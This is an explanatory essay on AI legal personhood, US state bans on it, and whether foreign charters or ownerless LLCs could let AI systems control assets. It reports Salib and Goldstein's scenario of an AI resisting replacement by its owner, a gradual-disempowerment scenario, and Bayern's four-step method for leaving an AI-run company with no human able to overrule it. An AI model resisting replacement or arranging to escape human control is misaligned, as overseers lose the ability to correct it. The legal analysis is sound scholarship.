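# Jurisdictional arbitrage against national limits on AI asset ownership

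## What is being restricted, and how a foreign charter could get round it

Jurisdictional arbitrage means moving a registration or an activity under another state's law to escape a rule. Shipowners do this when they register vessels in countries they have little connection with, and companies do it when they book profits in tax havens. Businesses run by artificial intelligence may do the same. Legislators in several American states have moved to bar AI systems from legal personhood, while Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has raised the idea of "non-human corporations". A business refused by its home country could, in principle, register in a more willing country and keep trading at home. The benefit would depend on what the home country had refused.

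### Legal personhood as a bundle

A legal person is anything that a legal system treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman 2026) explains that most legal systems have two sorts: natural persons, who have the status simply because they are human, and juridical persons, such as companies, which have it because the law grants it. When a bakery is a company, the company owns the ovens, is bound by the flour contract, and can be sued by a customer whom the bread makes ill. The shareholders normally lose no more than they put in, which is called "limited liability". *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel 2026) traces the modern version to the Dutch East India Company in 1602. Temples in India and a river in New Zealand are also legal persons, so the status does not require a mind.

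*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart and reassemble, much as a person may have the right to use a piece of land but not to sell it. A single woman in the early nineteenth century, for example, had limited legal personhood and gave up much of it to her husband when she married. According to Brakel, no American state let married women own property until New York did in 1848. Brakel also distinguishes the "thin" personhood of a company, chiefly the power to own property, make contracts and go to court, from the "thick" personhood of a citizen, who can also vote and speak freely.

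The dispute here is over the thin kind, whose core is a set of economic rights: the powers to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and hold accounts, with or without limited liability. AI systems currently have none of these. As Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, AI systems are themselves property, and the companies that made them decide what happens to them.

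AI systems can take part in commerce without formal legal status. Software agents already conclude trades and negotiate contracts, and American law validates the results by treating the software as an extension of whoever uses it. Chesterman compares the software to a pen, whose slips bind the writer. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to go further and use contracts and even courts to complete their tasks, still without formal status. The main limit on AI systems is therefore that they cannot keep what they earn by trading.

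### Four arrangements that look alike

"AI owning a business" may refer to any of four situations, and a foreign charter (the registration by which a state legally creates a company or similar body) has a different effect in each.

| Arrangement | Who holds the assets | Who decides | Who can stop it from inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as owner | The AI system itself | The AI system | Nobody |
| Human-owned company run by AI | The company, which humans own | The AI system | The shareholders |
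| Ownerless company run by AI | The company, which nobody owns | The AI system | Nobody |
| Company with nominal human officers | The company | The AI system in substance; humans sign | The officers, if they choose to |

The last three are all AI-controlled entities, meaning bodies whose decisions an AI system makes in practice, whoever formally owns them.

An ordinary charter creates a company, but the AI system remains a thing in law and cannot hold title itself. A state would have to confer a status on the system directly, and so far there have been only token gestures towards this. In 2017 Saudi Arabia gave "citizenship" to a humanoid robot called Sophia, and the European Parliament suggested that advanced robots might become "electronic persons". Chesterman calls these publicity stunts. A practical obstacle is that title needs a holder others can identify, and it is unclear whether that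 would be the model, one running copy of it, or all the copies together. Leibo and colleagues call the missing quality addressability. Companies get it from a register entry, a designated agent and a headquarters, which makes a company a convenient wrapper for an AI system.

Another case is a company that humans own and AI runs. Kolt describes a start-up whose founder gives a team of AI agents initial instructions, then leaves them to research the market, build a prototype and prepare an investor pitch without oversight. If the home state requires a human director, a foreign charter could remove that requirement. The gain would be modest, because the business would save a salary and some delay, while people would keep the profits and the power to dismiss the AI.

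A charter could matter most for an ownerless company. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay its own server costs and keeps running for years after its owner has died. To hold money lawfully, such a system needs a legal entity with no shareholders and no human in charge, which can exist only if some state's law allows it.

A company does not need a foreign charter if it has nominal human directors who approve whatever the AI system proposes. A law against AI directors does not apply to it, since on paper it has none. Because this domestic option is cheap, fewer businesses have a reason to go abroad. Those that do are mainly businesses that cannot find, do not trust or do not want a required human, meaning a person the law requires in the structure even where AI does the work.

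### Why states might withhold economic rights

Much of the opposition to letting AIs own assets starts from concern about wealth. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Brakel quotes, fears "corporations without humans" that become the most successful in the world, then lobby politicians and bring lawsuits with no people behind them. The Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group that published Brakel's essay, shares this fear, and its chairman, Max Tegmark, has said that granting robots rights would be the dumbest thing humanity has ever done. In a 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who went on to run Microsoft's AI division, similarly argued against building AI that seems to be a person.

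*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy even if no AI is hostile. It says economies serve people fairly well today because people are on both sides of most transactions. Labour takes around 60 per cent of American national income, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. If AI replaced most of that labour, wages and household spending would shrink, and production would follow whoever still had money to spend. Firms that kept humans in charge would lose to firms that did not. States that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to citizens, much as oil states do now. In the milder outcome, people would stay comfortable but steer less and less of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy. The paper adds that some AI systems may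 "effectively own themselves".

They list restricting AI ownership of assets as one remedy, alongside mandatory human oversight and progressive taxes on AI revenue. Even by their account it is a partial remedy, because the harm they describe comes from AI doing the work and making the decisions, and both can happen in companies that humans own outright. A ban on AI ownership would keep legal title and the income from capital in human hands, but it would not put humans back in charge. The forecast is also open to dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

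Brakel also objects that AI systems can be copied, so one system could become thousands of near-identical persons overnight. That is alarming for voting but much less so for property, since a human can already set up as many companies as they can afford to register. Brakel's objection about deterrence is harder to answer, because nobody knows whether a fine would affect an AI system as it affects a person, or whether the threat of being switched off would work like the threat of prison.

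A firm could also use an AI entity as a liability shield, letting it take risks that the firm would not take in its own name and abandoning it when it fails. Chesterman gives the example of a self-driving car with its own legal personality. The manufacturer could tell the victim to collect damages from the car, which owns nothing. He concludes that most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none has to and, for now, none should.

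American voters appear to agree. Noble Predictive Insights surveyed 2,585 people on June 1–4, 2026 for The Center Square, a news service. *Voters Split on Whether There's Enough AI Regulation, New Poll Finds* (The Center Square, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of the registered voters said AI should always be treated as a tool that humans control. Brakel reports that only 11 per cent thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The question contrasted tools with rights-holders, so the result is weak evidence of how the same voters would regard an ordinary company managed by an AI system.

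### Why states might grant them

Accountability can also be an argument for giving AI systems legal personality. If the self-funding AI system in Leibo and colleagues' example causes harm after its owner's death, the victim has nobody to sue. Courts long ago faced a similar problem in maritime law, where shipowners were distant or hid behind shell companies in uncooperative countries. They allowed claimants to sue the ship itself, and to have it seized and sold if nobody turned up to defend it. Claimants could likewise sue an AI system that had legal personality and its own money.

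Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare legal personhood for agents with registering every agent to a human or a firm that answers for whatever it does. Registration makes agents traceable, and Hadfield and Koh regard some such identity system as essential. But the law seldom holds people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent, and agents given instructions as loose as "go make $1 million" will commit many such acts. Personhood avoids that difficulty, provided the agent holds assets a court can seize. Arbel, Salib and Goldstein have proposed a special corporate form, the A-corp, designed with traceability in mind.

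In the debate over punishing AI systems, both camps accept that there is no point in suing a defendant with no assets. Opponents conclude that AI systems should not be defendants, while supporters conclude that they should own assets. Supporters have the stronger argument here, because seized money can compensate a victim whether or not the AI system minds losing it. But their argument depends on courts being able to reach the money. A ship eventually has to come into port, where a court can have it seized, but an entity with a foreign charter and foreign accounts may never come within a court's reach. Successful arbitrage would therefore weaken one of the main arguments for granting the rights.

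Salib and Goldstein make the most ambitious case, which is based on safety. They consider a future AI system at least as capable as a person, whose goals partly conflict with its owner's. The owner has every reason to replace it, since a system that shares 40 per cent of the owner's goals is worth much less to the owner than one that shares 80 per cent. The system can foresee this and has reason to resist, so the owner has reason to act first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Threats of punishment add little, because the system already expects to be shut down. A promise never to shut it down would be hard to believe, and would benefit the system only at the owner's expense.

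Trade is different, because both sides gain from it and can go on gaining. A simplified version of the comparison runs as follows. Let *v* be the value to the AI system of one round of trade, *δ* (between 0 and 1) the weight it gives to each round relative to the one before, and *W* what it expects to gain by attacking now. Trade without end is worth *v* + *δv* + *δ*²*v* + …, which adds up to *v*/(1 − *δ*), so peace pays when

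*v*/(1 − *δ*) > *W*.

With *v* at 1 and *δ* at 0.95, the left side is 20, so an attack would have to be worth twenty rounds of trade to tempt the system. Without enforceable contracts and property, *v* is close to zero and nearly any attack looks attractive. The argument weakens as AI systems become more powerful, because *W* grows, and if humans have nothing left to sell, because *v* falls. Salib and Goldstein reply to the second worry by arguing that humans may keep a comparative advantage in some work even when AI is better at all of it. They concede that rights would not solve every problem.

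Their argument works only if the AI system itself gains from the bargain. A human-owned company run by AI gives the system nothing, so only ownership by the system, or its control of an ownerless company, would provide the incentive. Harari and Kulveit and colleagues worry most about these company forms.

Others add commercial reasons. Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that if AI systems could demand wages, developers would recover their training costs only from systems that wanted to repay them, so they would have a reason to build such systems. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* bases its case on economic growth.

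The remaining claims are moral. The Sentience Institute, a research group, holds that legal personhood respects the interests of any being that can suffer, and the United Foundation for AI Rights has compared bans on AI personhood to the laws that denied women the vote. Harari replies that there is so far no evidence that AI systems feel anything. Even if they could suffer, that would be a reason to protect them from mistreatment, and only indirectly a reason to let them open a bank account.

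### The chain from a limit at home to a customer

Kulveit and colleagues write that restrictions will be much less effective if few countries adopt them, and that the more value a restriction gives up, the stronger the incentive to get round it. Harari raised a similar concern at Davos in January 2026, saying that some countries may recognise AI systems as legal persons while others resist, according to Digital Watch's report of the session, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). If leaders wait ten years to settle the question, he warned, "somebody else will already have decided it for you" (World Economic Forum, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026).

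That is too quick as a description of how law crosses borders. Imagine an AI system that sells translation services, in a country whose law forbids AI systems to own property or run companies. Call that country the restricting state. For a foreign charter to help, five things have to be true:

1. The limit at home catches the business. If a human director who signs everything would satisfy the law, there is nothing to escape.
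2. Some other state or special zone, the host state, is willing to register what the restricting state forbids.
3. The charter on offer confers the economic rights that the business lacks, and does not bring a required human back in through a rule on local agents or compliance officers.
4. The restricting state's courts accept that the foreign entity exists and has legal powers. Lawyers call this recognition. Without it the translation business could not sue a customer who refused to pay.
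5. The entity can reach customers and assets. A bank has to open an account for it, a cloud provider has to rent it servers, and clients have to be free to buy from it.

A foreign charter depends on registration, recognition and access to the home market, and it is worthless, or nearly so, if any one of these fails. The host state controls registration and its terms. Recognition and market access are largely up to the restricting state, along with banks and other firms that have their own reasons for caution.

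Chesterman expects that if one state gave AI systems legal personality, others would probably accept it. He states this in one sentence, as a general expectation, and does not discuss a country that has legislated against it. Such a country would have an obvious motive to refuse, but refusing would have a drawback, since its own firms might want to deal with the foreign entity. Harari described a similar dilemma at Davos, using the example of AI-designed financial instruments too complex for humans to regulate. A government could open its markets to them, or it could block them and cut itself off from the American financial system.

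## What the national limits forbid and where they stop

In most countries an AI system cannot own anything because no law has made it a legal person, even though no legislature has forbidden it from owning property. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) found no court or country that had recognised AI personhood, apart from Saudi Arabia's undocumented gesture towards the robot Sophia. Judges reach similar results in narrower disputes. In 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington, DC held that an AI system could not own the copyright in its work because it was not an "author" under the Copyright Act.

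An AI system would therefore face a limit on owning a business in its own name almost everywhere, with or without a ban. The American bans matter because they stop judges and officials from relaxing the default limit, and because some of the proposals also cover how companies are run.

### Europe's electronic persons

The European Union once considered changing the default. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to study a possible long-term status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. The status was meant to help compensate victims who could not show which human was at fault, by making the robot itself responsible for making good the damage it caused.

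More than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics objected to the idea in an open letter in 2018, arguing that it overrated what robots could do and that victims could prove liability without it. An expert group appointed by the Commission agreed in 2019 that the status was unnecessary, because existing people and organisations could be held responsible for the harm. The Parliament itself gave up the idea in October 2020, when it stated in a resolution on AI liability that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the companies that supply and use AI. It neither creates a new kind of legal person nor prohibits one, so the limit in Europe is still only that no law grants AI systems legal personality.

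### The American statutes

Idaho passed the first American ban on AI personhood in 2022. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) provides that artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". Liebman's account of the hearings shows that AI was a side issue. The farming industry had brought the matter to the sponsor, Tammy Nichols, out of concern about animal rights, and Nichols acknowledged that nobody was pressing for nonhuman personhood in Idaho.

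One of her examples nevertheless involved legal status crossing a border. She told a committee that an orangutan had come to Florida from a country that had made it a person, under an agreement that its personhood would follow it. Her statute does not clearly cover such a case, because it forbids granting personhood in Idaho and does not mention grants made elsewhere.

Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids government bodies, including the courts and the legislature, from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. Even if a foreign country made an AI system a legal person, a Utah judge could not treat it as one. The rule does not bind private firms, so a Utah bank could still deal with the system, but the bank could not sue it in a Utah court. The law may not survive in its present form. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights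 organisation, asked a state court to declare the law vague and unconstitutional.

North Dakota and Tennessee only changed a definition. An early version of the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's bill was harsher and would have denied AI, animals and corporations "any right personhood entails", though it spared existing companies. As enacted in 2023, *House Bill No. 1361* only excludes AI from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. That definition does not apply where the context requires another meaning or another statute defines the word differently, so it is weaker than a prohibition.

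Tennessee narrowed its bill in the same way. The draft also defined "life" and "human being", but Legilist's *SB 837* (2025) records that on April 6, 2026 the Senate reduced it to a statement that "person" does not include artificial intelligence, an algorithm, software, hardware or any type of machine. The House voted 93 to 2 for the bill and the Senate 26 to 6, and it became Public Chapter 781 on April 28, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). The law firm Orrick's tracker, *Tennessee*, gives April 23 as the effective date. It also lists "life" and "natural person" among the terms affected, which fits the draft but not the final law.

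Oklahoma nearly joined them. Its House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, but the bill stalled in the Senate. The sponsor, Cody Maynard, told HPPR that he would look at bringing back new versions (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026).

| State | Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it would deny to AI |
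|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 statute | In force | Personhood |
| North Dakota | 2023 definition | In force | The word "person" in state law |
| Utah | 2024 statute | In force; challenged in court | Personhood, including recognition of it |
| Tennessee | 2026 definition | In force | The word "person" in state law |
| Oklahoma | HB 3546 | Passed the House, stalled in the Senate | Personhood |
| South Carolina, Washington | Bills copied from Utah | Probably not passed | Personhood, including recognition of it |
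| Ohio | HB 469 | Unlikely to pass before the session ends | Personhood, ownership and management posts |
| Missouri | HB 1746 | Probably not passed | Personhood, ownership and management posts |
| Kentucky | Proposal of September 2026 | Announced | Personhood, and use as a shield from criminal liability |

Published totals differ because they include different things. Liebman counts two states, Idaho and Utah, because he leaves out definitions and wrote before Tennessee acted. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, put the number of states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood at four or more in November, which fits the four laws in force. The Regulatory Review counts nine because it includes bills as well as statutes. Missouri appears once in that total, although its legislators have proposed both a copy of Utah's list and a separate AI law. Kentucky would be a tenth. James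 (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic representative, is proposing the measure there, while Republicans sponsored most of the others.

None of the four laws in force has a separate rule on what AI may own or manage. Denying an AI system legal personhood already prevents it from holding title, so an express ban on ownership adds little restriction on the system itself. A ban on AI holding management posts adds much more, but so far it exists only in bills.

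### Ohio's bill and its Missouri counterpart

The most detailed proposal is the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025. Suppose an AI system runs an online hardware shop from Columbus. The bill would affect it as follows:

- Ownership (section 1357.05(A)): the system could not own, control or hold title to property of any kind, including financial accounts and digital assets. The stock, the web address and the bank balance would have to belong to someone else.
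- Attribution (section 1357.05(B)): whatever the system earned or managed would count as the property of "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation".
- Management (section 1357.04): if the founder named the system as director or manager of the shop's company, the appointment would be void.
- Liability (sections 1357.06 to 1357.08): if the system recommended the wrong wall fixings and a bookcase fell on a customer, the owner or user who directed the AI would be responsible. The developer would pay only if a defect in the design, construction or instructions had caused the injury. The customer could not hold the system itself liable.
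- Corporate veil (section 1357.11): the customer could reach a parent company or major backer by showing that someone had deliberately starved the shop's company of funds to avoid paying damages, or had used the corporate structure to hide or deflect liability. It would also be enough that the parent had directly controlled decisions about the AI while sheltering behind layers of companies.

Ohio's H.B. 469 defines "owner" unusually broadly, covering any person or company that creates, controls, deploys or operates the system, so a firm that rents an AI model could be its owner. Owners would also have to supervise any system that could foreseeably affect people's welfare or property, and failing to do so could count as negligence. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), written for Ohio's legislators, points out that the bill defines "emergent properties", meaning behaviour that nobody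 programmed, but never uses the term.

The Missouri General Assembly's *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* has nearly the same wording as Ohio's bill on ownership and void appointments. It attributes assets to "human individuals or legally recognized organizations", where Ohio's bill refers to a responsible "person", but the difference is small because Ohio's definition of a person already includes companies. The bills differ more on the corporate veil. Ohio's starts by protecting parent companies and then lists exceptions, while Missouri's authorises courts to hold them liable on much the same grounds after an AI system has caused significant harm, which is a more favourable starting point for victims.

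Technology companies opposed Claggett's bill. In *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood*, Evans (2025) reports that TechNet, a trade group whose members include several leading AI firms, called the bill's liability rules "an existential risk" for developers. TechNet also thought the definition of AI was too broad, as did Cory Scott, a cybersecurity specialist at Cleveland State University who otherwise liked the bill. He said the definition would cover spellcheckers and satellite navigation. Claggett promised amendments. The committee record in the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025) lists three hearings, the last on November 13, 2025. A year later, Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported that the state still had no substantial AI regulation and that legislators would probably miss their December deadline. Any bill that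 doesn't pass in the 2025–2026 session must be reintroduced.

A successor could also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force against state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". Maynard believes his Oklahoma bills would have escaped because none of them regulated how businesses use AI, which Ohio's bill does.

### Companies that an AI system runs

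All four laws in force leave companies unaffected, and Idaho's legislators intended this. Nichols's first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects". As Liebman notes, humans are animals and a corporation is arguably an inanimate object, so Nichols revised the draft to protect humans and corporations. The final text preserves the status of any "legal or business entity" that Idaho recognised before July 1, 2022.

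The clause's date may mean that it protects only kinds of entity that existed by then, such as the corporation, regardless of when a particular one is formed. On this reading, a new kind of company that a state creates for AI after 2022 would fall outside the clause. The ban would still apply only if Idaho found that the new company was itself "artificial intelligence" or an "inanimate object", and a court would probably hesitate to say that of a registered business.

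North Dakota's code is clearer and more favorable to companies chartered abroad. It counts an "organization" as a person, and the text published by Counsel Stack defines "organization" to include a "foreign or domestic" corporation, a limited liability company and "any legal or commercial entity". A company registered abroad and run entirely by AI therefore appears to qualify as a person, although the software itself does not.

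Tennessee's law leaves the same opening, because it denies personhood to an AI chief executive but does not remove it from the job. The sponsors acted partly because companies had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives, a practice they complained about in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). They also explained there that corporations could still count as persons.

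Linda Halsey, whose 2024 article Liebman cites, argues that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations" that operate through AI. The two can coexist in law, since the ban applies to the AI system and corporate personhood applies to the company. But if the aim is to keep AI systems from controlling wealth, a state achieves little by barring them from owning property while letting them direct a company that owns it. Hoel and Aguirre, who support strict limits, call the present position unstable for this reason. They point to Delaware's interest in a company form run entirely by an AI agent, which would give the agent corporate rights in practice.

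Ohio's bill would do more, since it voids the appointment of an AI manager, but its attribution rule could be circular. The bill assigns the assets to the person responsible for operating the AI system, and "person" includes any entity with legal personality under Ohio law. If the hardware shop belongs to a company with no shareholders, and that company operates the system, the responsible person could be the company itself. The company would then keep the money, under the AI system's direction. Missouri's phrase "legally recognized organizations" has the same weakness.

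If Ohio refuses to recognise the company, the company would not count as a legal person there, and a court would have to look for a human or another firm behind the system. For an ownerless company with a foreign charter, recognition could therefore decide who owns the business as well as whether the company can sue.

### Charters and developers out of reach

The Ohio bill's ban on AI managers would bind companies formed in Ohio with much more certainty than those formed elsewhere. On its face, the ban covers companies from anywhere, because it applies to "any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity" and does not mention where the entity was formed. But American courts normally apply the law of the chartering state to decide who validly runs a company. If another state or country allowed an AI manager, an Ohio judge would have to decide whether the bill overrides the courts' usual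 practice, and the text does not address that question.

The bill also leaves unclear what a void appointment would undo, because it has no rule on contracts that an AI system made while acting as manager. American law treats software as an extension of whoever uses it, so a customer could probably still hold the company to those contracts. The company would lack a valid manager on paper, but it could appoint a human who approved whatever the system proposed. The word "serve" in the ban might cover an AI system that manages without a title, but proving who really made the decisions would be difficult.

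Ohio's bill does not rank the parties that might be responsible for an AI system. Suppose someone downloads an AI model published abroad, gives it a cryptocurrency account and disappears, and the model keeps earning money by selling its services. Under the bill's wording, the responsible party might be the foreign developer, the missing deployer, or whoever operates the servers, if that counts as operating the system. If the assets went to the developer, it would receive a windfall from a stranger's project, which would hardly be a deterrent. If a court chose the deployer, nobody could find the owner. The bill does not provide for unclaimed assets to pass to the state.

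Even a correct answer would need enforcement. A court can order a local bank to freeze an account, but it can't freeze a digital wallet this way if only the AI system has the key. A developer with no business in Ohio could ignore a judgment unless a court in its own country enforced it.

Owners could make attribution harder still by creating many companies. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) presents a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, who treats AI personhood as a form of limited liability. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many, each with little money, which makes a minimum capital requirement for each entity ineffective. Many of the entities may also run on the same model, so one defect can cause harm through all of them at once, while the developer bears only a small part of the cost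 under current liability rules. Ohio's rule on the corporate veil could help a claimant against an owner who split a business this way, but the claimant would have to prove one of the rule's three grounds, possibly for each company separately.

### Are the bans premature?

Tony Rost, who wrote the Regulatory Review article, argues that legislators are settling a question that science has left open. He accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness. But he cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. None of the laws and bills he examined has an expiry date or calls for a scientific review. Rost would have preferred Oklahoma's ban to lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it, or to require them to reconsider it if a body such as the National Academies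 found that the science had changed. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, Sital Kalantry, a law professor at Seattle University, likewise called it "very premature" to decide on AI rights.

The sponsors mainly answer that waiting would help companies escape blame. Maynard told SAN that he wanted to "get out in front" so that firms could not shift responsibility for accidents onto their software. In the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026), he said his bill would prevent anyone from using AI to claim legal standing. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, similarly said that Ohio's bill would close a "dangerous loophole". Claggett also argues on religious grounds that only humans bear God's image, and he told Evans that a donkey that learned to speak would still not be human.

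A legislature can repeal an ordinary statute whenever it has the votes, so Rost overstates his case when he writes that the laws close the question permanently. His worry about inertia is more reasonable, and the sponsors would lose little by adding an expiry date, since the ban would protect victims until then. The defence that the sponsors are guarding against does not yet work, because even without a ban, AI systems are not persons and a firm cannot pass its liability to something that the law treats as its property.

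Neither side's argument about consciousness settles who should own assets. Companies aren't conscious, yet they have owned property for centuries. A legislature could give an AI system a bank account for the same practical reasons, or refuse one to a system it believed to be conscious. The timing of the bans on economic rights depends more on whether other governments are about to charter AI-controlled companies than on these arguments.

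## How existing company law can leave an AI system in control

A host state may not need to pass a new law. Since 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued that ordinary American company law already lets software run a business with no human owner or manager. If he is right, an AI system that cannot be a legal person can still exercise economic rights by controlling a company that has them.

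### The company without members

Bayern's argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), a common form for small American businesses. Like a corporation, an LLC can own property, make contracts and go to court, but the law sets very few rules for how it must be run. Its owners, called members, decide that in a private contract known as the operating agreement.

The agreement can give legal effect to a computer program. Some businesses already pay their owners by formulas that software calculates, and the result binds everyone even if no human follows the calculation. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern (2019) extends this to the whole business, arguing that the agreement could commit the company to do whatever an AI system decides, provided someone can prove the system's decisions to a court.

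Members can normally amend the agreement, however, so the system is independent only once they have gone. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company acts as the AI system determines.
3. The founder transfers to the company the system's hardware and any intellectual property in it.
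4. The founder resigns, leaving the company with no members.

Suppose the system sells online storage. After the last step, the company owns the servers, the customers' payments and the AI system itself, and nobody inside the company can overrule the system. The system is still legally the company's property, but the company does what the system decides. The system never becomes a member or manager, so the plan does not depend on anyone treating it as a person. Customers can still sue the company, and the state can still regulate or dissolve it.

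The serious dispute is over the last step. Nobody questions that one person can form an LLC or that an LLC can own a computer. One objection to the second step is that an agreement to obey software is too vague to enforce, but Bayern replies that courts enforce vaguer contracts and that the founder can make this one as precise as necessary.

### When the last member leaves

State laws have to provide for an LLC with no members because single-member LLCs are common and their owners die. *Death of Sole Member of Single-Member LLC* (2016) notes that such companies have largely replaced the sole proprietorship. Legislators wrote the rules mainly so that a family business could continue after its owner died, but Bayern's argument requires them to let a company remain without members permanently.

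Bayern's best authority is the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that is the basis of LLC law in more than twenty states. It was approved in July 2006, according to *The Next Generation*, an article by the act's two co-reporters. Under section 701(a)(3), an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) pointed out that this rule is not on the act's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change. He allowed that the omission might be an oversight. That became less plausible in 2013, when the official comment to a revised version described the whole section as default rules, except for dissolution by a court or by state officials. In a state that copied these provisions unchanged, the founder could apparently use the operating agreement to remove the 90-day limit.

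New York's law gives Bayern less support than he claims. He quotes a clause that lets an LLC continue for 180 days after its last member leaves, "or such other period" as the agreement provides. The full text, in the New York State Senate's *§ 701. Dissolution* (2014), lets the company continue only if, within that period, the last member's legal representative agrees in writing to continue it and to become a member or have an assignee become one. The period is therefore a deadline for finding a new member. An agreement might extend the deadline by a century, but a company that never found a member would never have met the condition. Bayern could still rely on the words "unless otherwise provided in the operating agreement", which come just before the condition. They might allow an agreement to keep the company going in some other way, although they more naturally allow it to change or remove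 the option to continue.

Delaware's law is stricter still. Under Delaware Code's *§ 18-801. Dissolution*, a company with no members dissolves unless someone joins within 90 days or another period set in the agreement. The new membership counts from the day the last member left, so legally there was no gap. Delaware Code's *§ 18-101. Definitions* also describes an LLC as having "1 or more members". A founder could again try setting an absurdly long deadline, but the text does not clearly permit a company meant to stay without members.

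Bayern writes that Virginia allows an LLC to begin without members and sets no default deadline for replacing the last member to leave. In Nevada, however, a sole member's status may pass to their heirs unless the company's documents provide otherwise, according to FindLaw's *§ 86.491. Events requiring dissolution and winding up of affairs*. If a founder there died before resigning, the AI system could become answerable to the founder's heirs.

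### Scherer's reply

The lawyer Matthew Scherer criticized Bayern's reading in blog posts in 2017 and then in the article *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer, 2018). Bayern's 2019 essay quotes and answers his objections.

Scherer starts from New York's definition of an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons" and concludes that a company stops being an LLC when it loses its last member. Bayern answers that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the dissolution section plainly allows for some companies to be without members for a while. This refutes the idea that the company ceases to exist at once, but it does not show that the company can last without members. Scherer's conclusion is probably right in New York and Delaware, because the dissolution rules lead to it regardless of the definitions.

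The objection is weaker under the uniform act. Scherer contends that the act requires either members or managers to run an LLC. But the act defines a member-managed company as one that is not manager-managed, so a company with neither still fits the definition. He also takes New York's use of "him or her" for a manager as a sign that legislators had humans in mind. But Bayern points out that companies have managed other companies for decades under statutes with such pronouns.

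They also disagree about what dissolution does. Scherer cited a New York ruling from 1934 that treated a dissolved corporation as extinct, but the state's highest court reversed it a year later. A dissolved company now goes through a period of winding up, in which it can still sue, sell property and pay its debts. Bayern adds that winding up can take years and that software could manage it. The AI system would gain little, though, because Delaware limits winding up to settling claims, closing the business and distributing what remains. The system could not lawfully keep trading as before.

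Scherer's broadest objection is that courts would reject the result as absurd even if the statute's text allowed it. Judges sometimes read a statute by its purpose when the literal meaning would produce something the legislature cannot have wanted, and they could well do so with a rule meant for grieving families. Bayern replies with the example of a robot-controlled LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company. If a court declared the company invalid, it would have to decide whether the seller got the house back and also kept the money. It is also unclear what legal wrong the neighbours have suffered.

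Bayern is persuasive about the neighbours but less so about other possible litigants. An unpaid supplier or the founder's heirs could have money at stake and a good reason to argue that the company had dissolved. He also wrote that a court would need a substantive reason to reject his technique. Idaho and Utah, which have both adopted versions of the uniform act, may since have provided one by forbidding AI personhood. Neither ban mentions companies that AI controls, but a judge who reads the LLC statute by its purpose could cite the ban as evidence of state policy.

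Past rulings give such a judge some support. Banteka (2021), in *Artificially Intelligent Persons*, studied American decisions on artificial entities since 1809 and concluded that the courts' approach does not support personhood for AI. That would count heavily against an AI system that sued in its own name, but less against Bayern's argument, which only requires a court to accept a company that the state has already registered.

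### Members who cannot interfere

The dissolution rules matter much less if the company keeps a member with no real power. One version Bayern describes uses two LLCs. The founder creates both, puts the AI system in charge of each, makes each company a member of the other, and resigns from both. Each company's only member is then the other company, which the same AI system controls.

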